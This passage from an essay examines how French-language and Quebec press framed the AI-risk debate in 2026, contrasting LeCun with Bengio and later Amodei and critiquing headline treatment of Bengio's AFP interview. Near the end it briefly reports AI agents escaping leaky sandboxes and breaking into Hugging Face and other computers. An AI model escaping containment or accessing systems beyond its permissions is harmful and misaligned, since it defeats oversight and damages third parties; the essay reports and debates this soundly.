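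*Deux « parrains de l'IA » et plus de 400 scientifiques*, from October 2026, reports a demand by two "godfathers of AI" and more than 400 scientists to disconnect AI models from the internet immediately. Like the signatures of May 2023, these names don't show what share of the field agrees. The many Canadian leaders who found the threat outlandish in 2023 are no better a sample, especially since some of them ran AI businesses.

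A survey of researchers is a better guide than either if it samples the whole field, reports how many people did not answer, and asks for a probability. Someone who puts the chance of extinction at 5% agrees with LeCun that it probably won't happen and with Bengio that it would be reckless to ignore, so a newspaper can't easily count that person on either side. If many researchers think this way, the main problem with the duel is that it leaves out views between "preposterous" and "catastrophe", rather than that it gives LeCun too much space.

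### Autumn 2026: LeCun against Amodei

The pairing was still in use in early 2026. PR Newswire's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks* (2026) announced the second edition of Bengio's report on 3 February, before a summit in India. Daou's essay on safety and innovation followed that month.

By September, the French-language press had turned to other opponents. Euronews' *Les alarmistes face aux partisans* (2026) clearly frames the debate as a conflict, setting "alarmists" against "supporters" and promising to tell readers who is who. The two people in its summary are Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, and Jensen Huang, of the chipmaker Nvidia. Four days earlier, Noovo Info in Quebec had published an AFP explainer, *Technologies apocalyptiques* (2026), which asked whether AI could kill us all and promised the views of "les experts". Its headline did not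 present the subject as a conflict.

In October, LeCun got a new opponent, Amodei. Forlini (2026), in *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*, reported for Fortune that LeCun considered Amodei "deluded". The French site Developpez.com then presented the interview, in *Yann LeCun, ex-directeur scientifique de l'IA chez Meta, dit n'avoir aucune crainte*, as a head-on clash between two visions of the industry, with LeCun representing an engineer's optimism and open source, and Amodei representing alarmed precaution and strict regulation. In November, Le Monde Informatique covered another dispute between the two, which began with a post by LeCun on X.

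This may be less of a change than it looks. LeCun had already accused the heads of AI companies of "fear-mongering" in October 2023. In the same period he wrote that people he disagreed with had "an unwarranted superiority complex" and trusted themselves, but not the public, with AI. That complaint fits Amodei, who heads an AI company, far better than it fits Bengio, a professor in Montreal.

In the Quebec press, meanwhile, *Un des pionniers de l'IA dit qu'il est temps de «se réveiller»* (Van Dyk, 2026) includes a photograph of Bengio with the Canadian and German ministers responsible for AI, taken in Montreal on 16 September. That day the two governments announced C$300 million (US$216 million) for LawZero, his non-profit, according to RTL Today's *'We're losing control,' AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio tells AFP* (2026). LawZero had started with $30 million. Reporters who mention LeCun's company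 when quoting him now have a much stronger reason to mention Bengio's funding when quoting Bengio.

Headlines from France to Haiti sharpened a quotation from the AFP interview by presenting "On perd le contrôle" as Bengio's own verdict. In the full sentence, he says that companies have good reason to say that things are going too fast and that "we're losing control". He plainly agrees with them, but he was pointing out that the alarm now came from the industry itself. He was also careful about the size of the danger, calling the destruction of humanity "an extreme" and adding that a shutdown of the banking system would still be very serious.

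Bengio and LeCun still disagreed. Bengio told AFP that the central threat was AI agents acting on their own, as when a swarm of OpenAI's agents broke into the platform Hugging Face in July. According to Constantin (2026), in *'I think he's completely deluded'*, LeCun blamed rogue agents on leaky sandboxes, meaning that engineers had failed to seal the closed environments in which they run such systems. That doesn't explain why an agent that got out then attacked somebody else's computers, but if better seals would have prevented the break-in, LeCun has a point about engineering. The disagreement was sharper and more concrete than in 2023, with real incidents to argue over, and it reached the public in two separate interviews about two weeks apart.

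AFP's French dispatch named LeCun once, as a co-winner of the Turing Award. The longer English version left him out and named only Hinton as Bengio's co-winner.
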